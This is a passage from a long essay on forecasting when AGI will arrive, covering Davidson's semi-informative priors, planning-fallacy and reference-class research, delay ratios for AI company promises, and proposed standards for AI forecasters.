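An X of 300 is more pessimistic than it may sound. With one virtual success, the median wait at the start is X − 1 years, so a forecaster in 1956 would have had a median arrival date of 2255. After n failures the median wait is X + n − 1 years, so each failure adds a year to the wait. By the end of 2026 the median date would be 2395.

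### Where the 1 in 300 came from

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, giving most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successful research efforts, which had taken a median of 75 years. In his shorter account, he shows how fast such work can go with examples such as the atomic bomb, which existed by 1945 even though physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930. Because he had picked out successes, he cautiously allowed for failures by assuming a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research, which gives an X of 300. A more optimistic assumption of 50% within fifty years gives an X of about 50.

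Davidson's other classes mostly set upper limits. One contained technologies that transformed work and society, of which he counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in ten thousand years suggests a tiny yearly chance, but he assumed that such changes are likelier in years when technology in general improves faster, which raised the limit to about 1 in 130 for a modern year. Another class covered the other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. Giving each of them the same high chance as AGI would imply far more breakthroughs than anyone should expect, so he set a limit of 1 in 100. The last class drew on AI Impacts' finding that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. Davidson gave this class the least weight because he doubted that building AGI was much like proving a theorem.

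He called all four arguments fairly weak and said someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. An X of 100 gives a 9% chance by 2036, and an X of 1,000 gives 1.5%, so the choice of X changes the answer far more than the 64 failures do. Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), wrongly gives his first-trial probability as 4%. His first-trial probability is 1/300, which leads to a 4% chance by 2036.

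Sempere suspected that the method counted the failures twice. People know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work haven't produced it, so a forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability for that reason has already used the failures once. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he admitted that hindsight might have influenced his range, which would make it too low. This is a serious problem for the method, because anyone choosing a first-trial probability today already knows that the last seventy years didn't produce AGI.

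### Counting researchers and computing power

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so counting both years as equal trials is odd. Davidson tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research done so far. He set the percentage so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would have one trial a year. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year.

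At that rate each calendar year contains about two and a half trials, so the 64 years to 2020 become roughly 160 failures and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 new trials. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 459/499, or 8%. The extra failures lower the chance of success in each trial, but there are enough extra future trials to double the overall chance.

The third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. To decide how much weight to give each trial, Davidson used an OpenAI finding about ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given score 44-fold, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. He inferred that one doubling of research was equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

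The result is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He then considered estimates based on the human brain and on evolution. Some of these leave out attempts made before computers were powerful enough to have had a chance, and they raised his central figure for this version to 15%.

His three central figures of 4%, 8% and 15% average 9%. He also allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible and gave less weight to versions that had expected AGI to exist already, which brought the overall figure to about 8%. His low and high estimates came from changing several choices at once:

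| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on starting in 2000, not 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on counting research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on counting computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
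| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% is what he found plausible, not a statistical margin of error.

### What the critics said

The formula treats every year of AI research as having had the same chance of success, although nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1957. Davidson agreed that this was unrealistic and tested models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these models, the yearly chance is very low at first, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model, and the figure for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The figures stay close together because he assumed nothing about how many achievements were still missing in 2020.

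Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, still thought it paid too little attention to change over time. The chance of success might shift after each breakthrough, or if a government turned against AI research or a country attacked a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach "useless", arguing that no event clearly counts as the first trial and that there is no sensible way to give it a probability.

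The start date is also debatable. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so someone could start counting in 5000 BC, which reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. Davidson answered that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one, since technology hardly changed then. He weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With X at 300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3%. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. The start date makes little difference if the first-trial probability is low.

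Alan Hájek, the philosopher who wrote about the reference class problem, reviewed the report with Jeremy Strasser. They objected that the overall figure, 7.3% in the draft they read, was too precise for such vague underlying judgements. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), Robin Hanson complained that readers had to dig through the paper to find its key assumptions.

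Halpern thought it was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, and that if people wanted a single number, this one was as reasonable as any. But he wouldn't have bet on it, and he didn't think a single number was enough. Someone might give heads a 50% chance because they know the coin is fair, or because they know nothing about it, and the number alone doesn't distinguish the two. He would keep several probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose the action with the least potential regret.

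Davidson's reply to Halpern used an example to show how this could change a decision. Suppose there are five equally trusted models, and only one predicts that AGI is near. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who goes by the average won't invest. But investing when AGI is far away loses only 1, while not investing when it is near loses 2, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret will invest.

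### Empty drawers

In some searches, a failure makes success on the next try more likely. Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold analysed one in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (1994). A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers and is equally likely to be in any of them, so each drawer has a 10% chance of holding it. This is as if there were ten equally likely places, two of them outside the desk.

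If the first drawer is empty, nine places are left. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 1/10 to 1/9, while the chance that it is in the desk at all falls from 80% to 7/9, or 78%. After seven empty drawers, three places are left, and only one of them is in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer has then risen to 1/3, and the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 1/3.

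In Davidson's formula, each failure makes the next attempt look less promising, because a failed year is a sign that AGI is hard and doesn't use up any of a limited number of places to look. Whether the wait for AGI should make someone more or less hopeful about next year therefore depends partly on whether they know of a limit. For example, someone might be confident that AGI needs no more computation than evolution used to produce human brains. Each increase in computing power that fails to produce AGI would then leave fewer amounts of computation to try.

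Davidson said that his formula handles such limits badly. As an alternative, he spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computing power between a lower and an upper limit. This gave about 22% by 2036, twice the 11% from his main method of counting computing power. He attributed the high figure to the alternative's later start date.

His treatment of impossible AGI is more like searching a desk for a letter, where each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is elsewhere. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise expects it to be fairly easy, setting X at 10. After 64 failures, the chance that it is impossible has risen to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. With X at 100, the chance that it is impossible rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. The forecaster who expected AGI to be easier ends up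 giving it a slightly lower chance, because the same failures are stronger evidence to that forecaster that it is impossible.

### The 2021 figure after five years

Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI didn't exist yet. He recognised that ignoring what AI systems could do made his 2021 figures for the next few years too high, because the best systems were clearly far from AGI. He therefore also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 assuming it would not arrive by the end of 2025, and got 4.6% instead of 8%.

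That assumption turned out to be true, but this is only weak evidence of whether the 8% was a good estimate. The two figures imply that he had given AGI only about a 4% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025, so he already expected it not to arrive in those years. Most of the drop to 4.6% comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen.

The evidence he left out now mostly favours earlier dates. The person in isolation wouldn't know that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem or that it writes most of Anthropic's code. One of the four reference classes is also out of date. The 1 in 170 chance for mathematical conjectures came from a period before AI began to solve open problems, and a base rate can change quickly when methods change.

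*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of promoting dates for AGI that were too late, with Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast as its main example. The charge fits Davidson's 8% less well, because he presented it as a starting point for people to adjust after looking at AI itself. That adjustment can be large. Someone who starts from 4.6% and thinks the progress of the last five years was ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't would raise their estimate to about 33%.

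## Correcting a promised date for past delays

Forecasters can use the seventy-year wait for AGI to estimate the probability that it arrives in a given year, but they can't use it to correct a company's promise to release something in 12 months. To correct that date, they need earlier promises with known outcomes. Psychologists and transport planners have collected many of these, mostly for tasks far easier than building AGI.

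In their first study of the planning fallacy, Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5, a delay ratio of about 1.6. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

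The predictions were still useful for comparing students, because those who expected to take longer usually did (correlation 0.77). Someone who knew about the bias could have lengthened every predicted time without changing the students' order.

A later experiment tested whether remembering past delays helps. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some first recalled when they had finished similar work. Others did the same and also described how this assignment could follow that pattern.

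| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did little by itself. When students applied it to the new assignment, the bias disappeared, but their individual predictions were no more accurate, because they now guessed too long about as often as too short. Correcting for delays can therefore make a set of forecasts right on average without making each one less uncertain.

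### Kahneman and Tversky's five steps

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a procedure for correcting an expert's forecast. Their example is a publisher who wants to know how many copies a book will sell.

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Find the average outcome and the spread. Suppose these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Ask the expert for an estimate based on the details of the case. The expert likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
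4. Estimate how predictable the outcome is, ideally from the correlation between past predictions and results. If there are no records, ask how often the expert could pick the better seller of two manuscripts. An expert who would be right 80% of the time and wrong 20% scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
5. Move the estimate towards the average, keeping only that fraction of the distance between them. This gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

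If the expert had no ability to predict sales, the answer would be 4,000 for every book, and if the expert could predict them perfectly, it would stay at 12,000.

Similarly, if the correlation is r, the range around the estimate for one book should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. A correlation of 0.4 makes it only 8% narrower, so a little skill justifies very little extra confidence. People usually claim far more confidence than that. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time.

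New products are hard to compare with one another, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest predicting the percentage by which a project will exceed its plan. Two projects with nothing else in common may have had equally unrealistic budgets. Schedules can be compared in the same way with a delay ratio, which is the actual time divided by the promised time. Suppose a company's products have taken twice as long as promised on average, but a forecaster who has studied the next one expects a ratio of 1.2. If the correlation between such forecasts and the actual ratios has been 0.5, the corrected ratio is 2 − 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 1.6, and a promise of 12 months becomes about 19.

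Many planners add extra time for delays. Kahneman and Tversky thought this rarely worked, because people start from the original date and don't move far enough from it. They also admitted that nobody had systematically tested the procedure they proposed, and that some questions have almost no past cases to draw on, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. Forecasting the arrival of AGI has more in common with that question than with forecasting a book's sales.

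### Flyvbjerg's uplifts

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned these ideas into reference class forecasting, a method that governments could use routinely. Planners collect comparable finished projects and plot how far each one went over its estimate (Flyvbjerg, 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). They then decide how much risk of an overrun they can accept and add the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the new estimate.

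Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads contained 172 projects. If a government accepts a 50% risk of going over budget, the uplift is 15%, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £115 million. Reducing the risk to 20% requires an uplift of 32%, and reducing it to 10% requires 45%. The equivalent uplifts for railways are 40%, 57% and 68%.

The acceptable risk depends on how much harm an error would do. A government with many projects can use the 50% figure, because savings on some will offset overruns on others, but a city building a single tram line may need more protection. These uplifts protect against delays and cost overruns. Someone preparing for the dangers of AGI has more to fear from an early arrival, and would need to look at the early end of the range.

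Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, revised the figures for the British government and added schedules. Converted to delay ratios, counted from the decision to build, they look like this:

| Type of project | Projects | Median ratio | Ratio that 80% stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Roads | 340 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
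| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| IT, all countries | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| IT, Britain only | 36 | 1.51 | 2.40 |

Of these, IT projects are the most similar to AI products. The median IT project worldwide finished on time, but the median British one took 50% longer than planned. A forecaster correcting a promise of 12 months would therefore leave it at 12 based on the worldwide projects, or extend it to 18 based on the British ones.

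A small reference class can also be misleading. Flyvbjerg's 40% uplift for railways came from 46 projects, but when Oxford Global Projects had data on 355, the median cost overrun was only 19%. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for the method. Nobody has published a list of even 20 dated promises by AI companies that includes both kept and broken ones.

There is fairly good evidence that uplifts improve budgets. Britain made the method compulsory in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that. They went over budget by an average of 5%, compared with 38% for earlier public projects. The government had aimed for half of them to stay within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners used a different method and aimed for 70%, only 53% of 68 projects stayed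 within budget.

But the earlier British figure covers large public projects in general, so some of the improvement may come from comparing different kinds of work. Park also counted only completed projects, which leaves out many of the worst. And an uplift reduces overruns by making the budget bigger, so the projects didn't necessarily become cheaper. The British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. As with the students' assignments, the correction seems to have removed most of the bias but left much uncertainty about each case.

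In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mixed but generally favourable results. *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* found that the method predicted both cost and time better than two common alternatives, but, according to the review, only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A study of a large Danish public project found no improvement.

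The review also describes how a sponsor who expects officials to add 40% can defeat the method by submitting a lower estimate. AI companies could likewise promise earlier dates if everybody automatically doubled their timelines.

A project without precedent can't be compared with past projects of the same kind. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one team that Cantarelli and colleagues cite recommends comparing such a plant with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. A forecaster could try this for AGI, but would again face the reference class problem of deciding which projects are similar enough.

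### Delay ratios for AI promises

Todd's rule of thumb is that something company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months, a delay ratio between 1 and 3. At that ratio, something promised in 12 months would take 12 to 36 months.

For a single figure, the forecaster can take the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of 12 × 36, or about 21 months. That is 1.73 times the lower end, and the upper end is 1.73 times that. The ordinary midpoint, 24 months, is twice the lower end, but the upper end is only 1.5 times 24. The geometric midpoint makes sense when errors multiply, so that taking twice as long as expected is as likely as taking half as long.

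Todd's rule doesn't assign probabilities to dates within the range, so 21 months is a reasonable median rather than a measured one. The range also excludes products that arrive early or take more than three times as long as promised.

Some of the best-known promises about AI show how hard it is to calculate even one ratio:

| Promise | Time promised | Result so far | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
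| Amodei in 2025: AI will write 90% of code | 6 months at most | True at Anthropic within 18 months | At most 3 |
| Brin in 2012: people will be able to experience driverless cars | 5 years at most | Public taxi service in Phoenix after 8 years | 1.6 |
| Musk in 2024: AGI "next year" | 19 months at most | No AGI after 30 months | More than 1.5 |

These results depend on how the promises are read. Amodei's has not yet been fulfilled if he meant all code everywhere, and the ten-year version of Brin's came true early, at a ratio of 0.8, if the Phoenix taxis count. Forecasters who collect such promises should decide what would fulfill each one before looking at when it happened, because otherwise they can easily choose definitions that give the answer they expect.

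### Promises that are still open

Musk's promise has no final ratio yet because AGI has not arrived. Leaving the promise out would make the average delay look too short, and so would counting today as AGI's arrival date.

Survival analysis solves this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their full survival times are unknown. Forecasters can apply it to promises by recording Musk's promise as "not yet at 1.5" and using only that information.

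Suppose a company has made five promises. It kept three of them, at ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The other two are still open, a recent one at a ratio of 1.2 and an old one at 4. The calculation follows the share of promises still waiting as the ratio rises:

- At a ratio of 1, the company keeps one promise out of five, so 80% are still waiting.
- At 1.2, the recent promise drops out of the count, because nobody knows yet what will happen to it after that. Three promises remain.
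- At 1.5, the company keeps one of those three. The share still waiting falls by a third, from 80% to 53%.
- At 2.5, it keeps one of the remaining two, and the share halves to 27%.

The median ratio of actual to promised time is 2.5, the lowest ratio by which more than half of the promises had come true. The median for only the three kept promises is 1.5. A new promise of 12 months would become 30 months if the correction includes promises still open, and 18 months if it doesn't.

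The method assumes that promises which drop out of the count early have the same prospects as those that stay in. If the company had quietly removed its most hopeless promises from the list, the method would underestimate the delay.

The thesis study shows the same problem in real data. Buehler and colleagues stopped keeping records two semesters after their survey, when four of the 37 students still hadn't finished. The average of 55.5 days leaves those four out, so it is too low. The median for all 37 would not have had this problem, because it depends only on when the 19th student finished.

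A forecaster has to allow separately for promises that will never be kept. About 40% of the textbook teams Seymour Fox remembered never finished, and the rest took seven to ten years. Half of all the teams had therefore finished only when five-sixths of the successful ones had, probably close to the ten-year mark. If more than half had failed, there would have been no median finishing time.

### From six months to ten years

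If AGI is promised in ten years, multiplying by ratios between 1 and 3 gives a wait of 10 to 30 years. The forecaster would then be using a rule based on delays of a few months to choose between dates up to 20 years apart.

Short and long promises can go wrong for different reasons. A six-month promise is usually about something the company has already partly built. Some delays have a fixed length, such as three extra months of safety testing. That turns six months into nine, a ratio of 1.5, but adds only 2.5% to a ten-year plan. But a ten-year promise often depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and there is no obvious limit to how long those may take. The ratio for long promises could therefore be smaller than the ratio for short ones, or much larger.

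Existing data don't settle which correction to use. In the experiment with the computer assignment, students with a one-week deadline predicted 3.9 days and took 4.3, while those with a two-week deadline predicted 7.9 and took 9.1. The ratios of actual to predicted time were nearly the same, at 1.10 and 1.15. But the type of task made a large difference, since the ratio was about 1.8 for schoolwork and household tasks that students had chosen themselves.

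Oxford Global Projects found that transport projects planned to last three years typically went 13% over budget, compared with 20% for five-year projects and 30% for ten-year ones. The trend was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for project type, so longer projects may have had bigger overruns largely because they were different kinds of project. A ten-year promise of AGI also differs from a six-month promise of a new chatbot in much more than length. The 1-to-3 range is a sensible starting point for promises of about a year, but for AGI it is little better than a guess.

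### Combining a model with a base rate

When the forecast comes from a model of AI progress, the forecaster can combine it with a base rate. Suppose the model gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and Davidson's formula gives about 3%. A forecaster who puts 70% of the weight on the model and 30% on the base rate calculates

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 3% = 35.9%, or about 36%.

Almost all of this comes from the model. Increasing the base rate from 3% to 10% would raise the total only to 38%, while cutting the model's weight to 50% would reduce it to about 27%. The weight therefore matters far more than the exact base rate, but there is no record of past AGI arrivals from which to calculate the weight.

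This calculation suits a forecaster who thinks either the model or the base rate is roughly right but isn't sure which. A forecaster who thinks each is partly right could instead average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 26% with the same weights. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the method of combining the two figures.

The forecaster should average the probabilities, not the dates. Davidson's formula puts the median arrival of AGI in 2395. A weighted average of 2036 and 2395 is about 2144, which would be a strange forecast from someone who gives AGI a 36% chance by 2036.

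The weights should also change as time passes. The chance of 2036 ending without AGI is 50% under the model and 97% under the base rate. If that happens, the weight on the model should fall from 70% to 55%.

There is a little evidence that such combinations help. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a method that starts from the results of a reference class and updates them with a model's forecast. In a test that used simulated decisions instead of real projects, the method's errors were smaller than those of either source alone.

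### Moving the date, widening the range or mixing

These methods make three different corrections. Here is what each does to a forecast, made at the end of 2026, that gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2036:

| Correction | Effect on the forecast | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the date | A ratio of 1.73 turns ten years into 17, so the median becomes 2044 | Similar forecasts have mostly missed in the same direction, by a known amount |
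| Widening the range | The median stays at 2036, but much earlier and much later dates become more likely | Similar forecasts have missed by a lot in both directions |
| Mixing in a base rate | The chance by 2036 falls to 36% | The whole model may be wrong, and the forecaster has an alternative |

Correcting for past delays works best on the date a company announces for its own product. To correct a date for AGI, a forecaster would have to use the ratio of actual to promised time from such products.

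Widening the range of dates suits a plan or model that is still rough. When Oxford Global Projects compared railway schedules at different stages of planning, the median overrun was 20% both at the decision to build and at the stage before it. But 80% of projects overran by no more than 61% when measured from the decision to build, and by no more than 78% when measured from the earlier stage. The less mature plans therefore needed more allowance for a very long delay, but not a later median.

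Mixing also makes the median later. In the example, the combined forecast reaches 50% only when the model alone gives about 70%. That may take just a few more years if the model's probability rises quickly after 2036, but it could take decades if the probability rises slowly.

A forecaster can use more than one correction, provided that each deals with a different problem.

### Delays that a trend already includes

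The planners of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its basic cost at £255 million, then added £64 million for unexpected costs and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan using Flyvbjerg's method. Flyvbjerg reports that the firm applied the 57% uplift to the £255 million and got £400 million. Applying it to the £320 million would have given about £502 million and counted much of the same risk twice. Oxford Global Projects tells planners to use uplifts only on estimates that contain no such allowance.

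An AI forecast can include an allowance for delays even if nobody added one. Suppose tests of models at release show that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every six months. If AI needs six more doublings to reach some level of ability, the trend implies that this will take three years.

Some of those models may have come out later than their makers promised. The trend uses their actual release dates, so it already includes those delays. If every model had been on time, the measured doubling time would have been shorter. Multiplying the three years by 1.73 would give just over five, which assumes that each doubling will now take more than ten months. Past delays are not a good reason to expect such a slowdown, though a forecaster might have other reasons to expect one.

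The trend doesn't include every possible delay. Companies may face shortages of electricity or money that they didn't face while the trend was being measured. A model that reaches the necessary score may still need years of work before it becomes a reliable product, as Google's Duplex did. The forecaster may also have misjudged how many doublings AGI requires. Each of these could justify a later date or a wider range.

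Some forecasts extend a trend by assuming that new data centres will open on schedule. Those opening dates are promises, so a forecaster can reasonably apply a delay ratio from large construction projects to them. This correction changes only the opening dates, not the measured part of the trend.

Mixing can also count evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster gives a model 90% of the weight, then cuts that weight to 70% because AGI has not arrived in seventy years. If the remaining 30% goes to a base rate calculated from those seventy years, the long wait has lowered the forecast twice. The forecaster could avoid this by choosing the weight on other grounds, such as how well similar models have predicted AI progress.

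## Standards for people who call themselves AI forecasters

Marcus called it inexcusable for people who call themselves forecasters to ignore past delays, which implies that the title carries obligations. Anyone can call themselves an AI forecaster, while doctors have to pass exams to use their title. A fair standard has to rest on evidence about what makes forecasts accurate, or on what others need in order to check them.

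### What an hour of training did

The Good Judgment Project tested ways to improve forecasts in four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to a training course or a control group, and each year offered them 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The course took at most an hour and taught people to start from comparison classes, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

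The project measured errors with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The project used an older version that runs from 0 to 2.

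Trained forecasters' average scores were 10% better than the control group's in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. These gains are modest, but the training took only an hour, and it probably caused them, since forecasters were assigned to it at random.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the last year, trained forecasters averaged a score of 0.17 when they ticked a box to say they had used comparison classes, and 0.37 when they ticked nothing. But many of the questions where they ticked the box may have been easier. Forecasts whose explanations mentioned a post-mortem had the worst average, 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after bad forecasts.

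In the first year, the project also taught a third group to work with scenarios. These volunteers learned to question their assumptions, look for the main causes, imagine the best and worst cases, and give a range of outcomes. Their scores were 11% better than the control group's, about the same gain as from the course on comparison classes, so using base rates is not the only way to improve. But the scenario group still had to give a probability for every question, which is different from writing a detailed story about one future.

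In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues studied forecasters' written explanations rather than the boxes they ticked. They trained a program to detect comparison classes in those explanations. For example, one question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster used no comparison class and wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used one by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017.

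Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people hired online for a 2019 tournament, and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project. Squaring these correlations suggests that the use of comparison classes statistically accounts for about 3% to 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. People who weighed opposing arguments were also more accurate, by a similar amount.

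In the project's last year, accuracy correlated at 0.33 with the comparison classes that the program found in the text, but only at 0.15 with the boxes forecasters ticked. An explanation that contains the history is therefore a stronger sign of accuracy than a forecaster's assurance that they considered it. Karvetski and colleagues add that the outside view won't always be more accurate, since a shrewd reading of an unusual leader can be better than a crude comparison.

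### From months to decades

All of this evidence comes from short-range questions. The 2019 questions stayed open for an average of 97 days, and most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019). The superforecasters' errors on AI suggest that skill may not carry over to a new subject, even on fairly short-range questions.

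Muehlhauser searched for a study that had scored a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found none without serious flaws. The old forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody could tell whether someone who was right half the time had been well calibrated, at 50% confidence, or badly overconfident, at 90%. The studies also rarely compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions had been easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check the results, so their forecasters had little reason to take care.

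A small study has since filled part of the gap. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, had asked people in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate their answers were. Specialists had a better average Brier score than non-specialists on which countries would openly become nuclear powers (0.034 against 0.057). They also beat a rule that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. But specialists did no better than non-specialists on border changes and secession (0.097 against 0.092).

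Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most of them spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects in which change is slow and has known warning signs. Their results suggest that some experts can forecast decades ahead, but an expert can't assume that this is possible in their own subject. The nuclear specialists could study countries that had already built a bomb, but AI forecasters have no earlier arrival of AGI to learn from.

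Forecasting AGI gives experts neither the repetition nor the quick feedback they need to improve, but parts of the problem offer both. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores, spending on computing and rate of algorithmic improvement, then check the results. Steinhardt's forecasts got much better after one round of this. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a recent RAND tournament, breaks questions down in a similar way. According to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, he first gets a base rate from historical data and then builds quantitative models.

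AI forecasters can therefore earn a track record on individual parts of the problem, but not on the last step, judging what combination of abilities would amount to AGI. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay about a forecasting tournament, suggests that "forecast" may be the wrong word for long-range answers because they read more like opinion polls. This seems right about an AGI date given on its own, but it is too harsh on a date derived from measurements, since other people can test the measurements and argue about the last step.

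### Six duties

The tournament evidence gives some direct support for using reference classes. Most of the other duties below are here because, without them, nobody can tell whether the forecaster is any good. An outsider can check all six duties from the forecaster's published work.

| Duty | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Name the reference classes considered | The forecaster mentions no past cases, or says only that they thought about the history |
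| Show the adjustment, or say why there is none | The forecaster admits that earlier dates were wrong, then gives a new one as if this made no difference |
| Publish a full distribution | The forecaster gives a single year, with no probabilities for earlier or later ones |
| Define the event | The forecaster predicts "AGI" without saying how anyone would know it had arrived |
| Record revisions | A new date replaces the old one, and the old one disappears |
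| Score past forecasts | The forecaster lists the hits and leaves out the misses |

Publishing a full distribution keeps readers from confusing the most likely year with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2031, and a journalist could honestly report either. The distribution also shows the probability the forecaster gives to AGI arriving after 2100 or never, and two people with the same median may disagree widely about that.

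Writing out the whole distribution also exposes contradictions. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly a yearly risk adds up. If AGI has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Someone who says 5% for next year and 10% for the decade must expect the yearly chance to fall sharply, and should explain why.

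Muehlhauser illustrates the need for precise definitions with two old forecasts for the year 2000. One, made in 1972, was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million. The other, made in 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Anyone can mark the first right or wrong, but it is unclear whether the second covers a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that only plays chess. He admits that most of the forecasts his own organisation made about its grants were imprecise too, because pinning down what really mattered would have taken too much work. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, but a rough test for AGI is much better than none.

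Changing a date is often a good sign. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that frequent updating was one of the habits that predicted accuracy. Forecasters who change a date should leave the old forecast visible and say what changed. Marcus (2026) applies this standard in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, where he accuses Musk of quietly moving the date. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two predictions describe somewhat different abilities, so Musk could call the second one new, but he should still explain what happened to the first.

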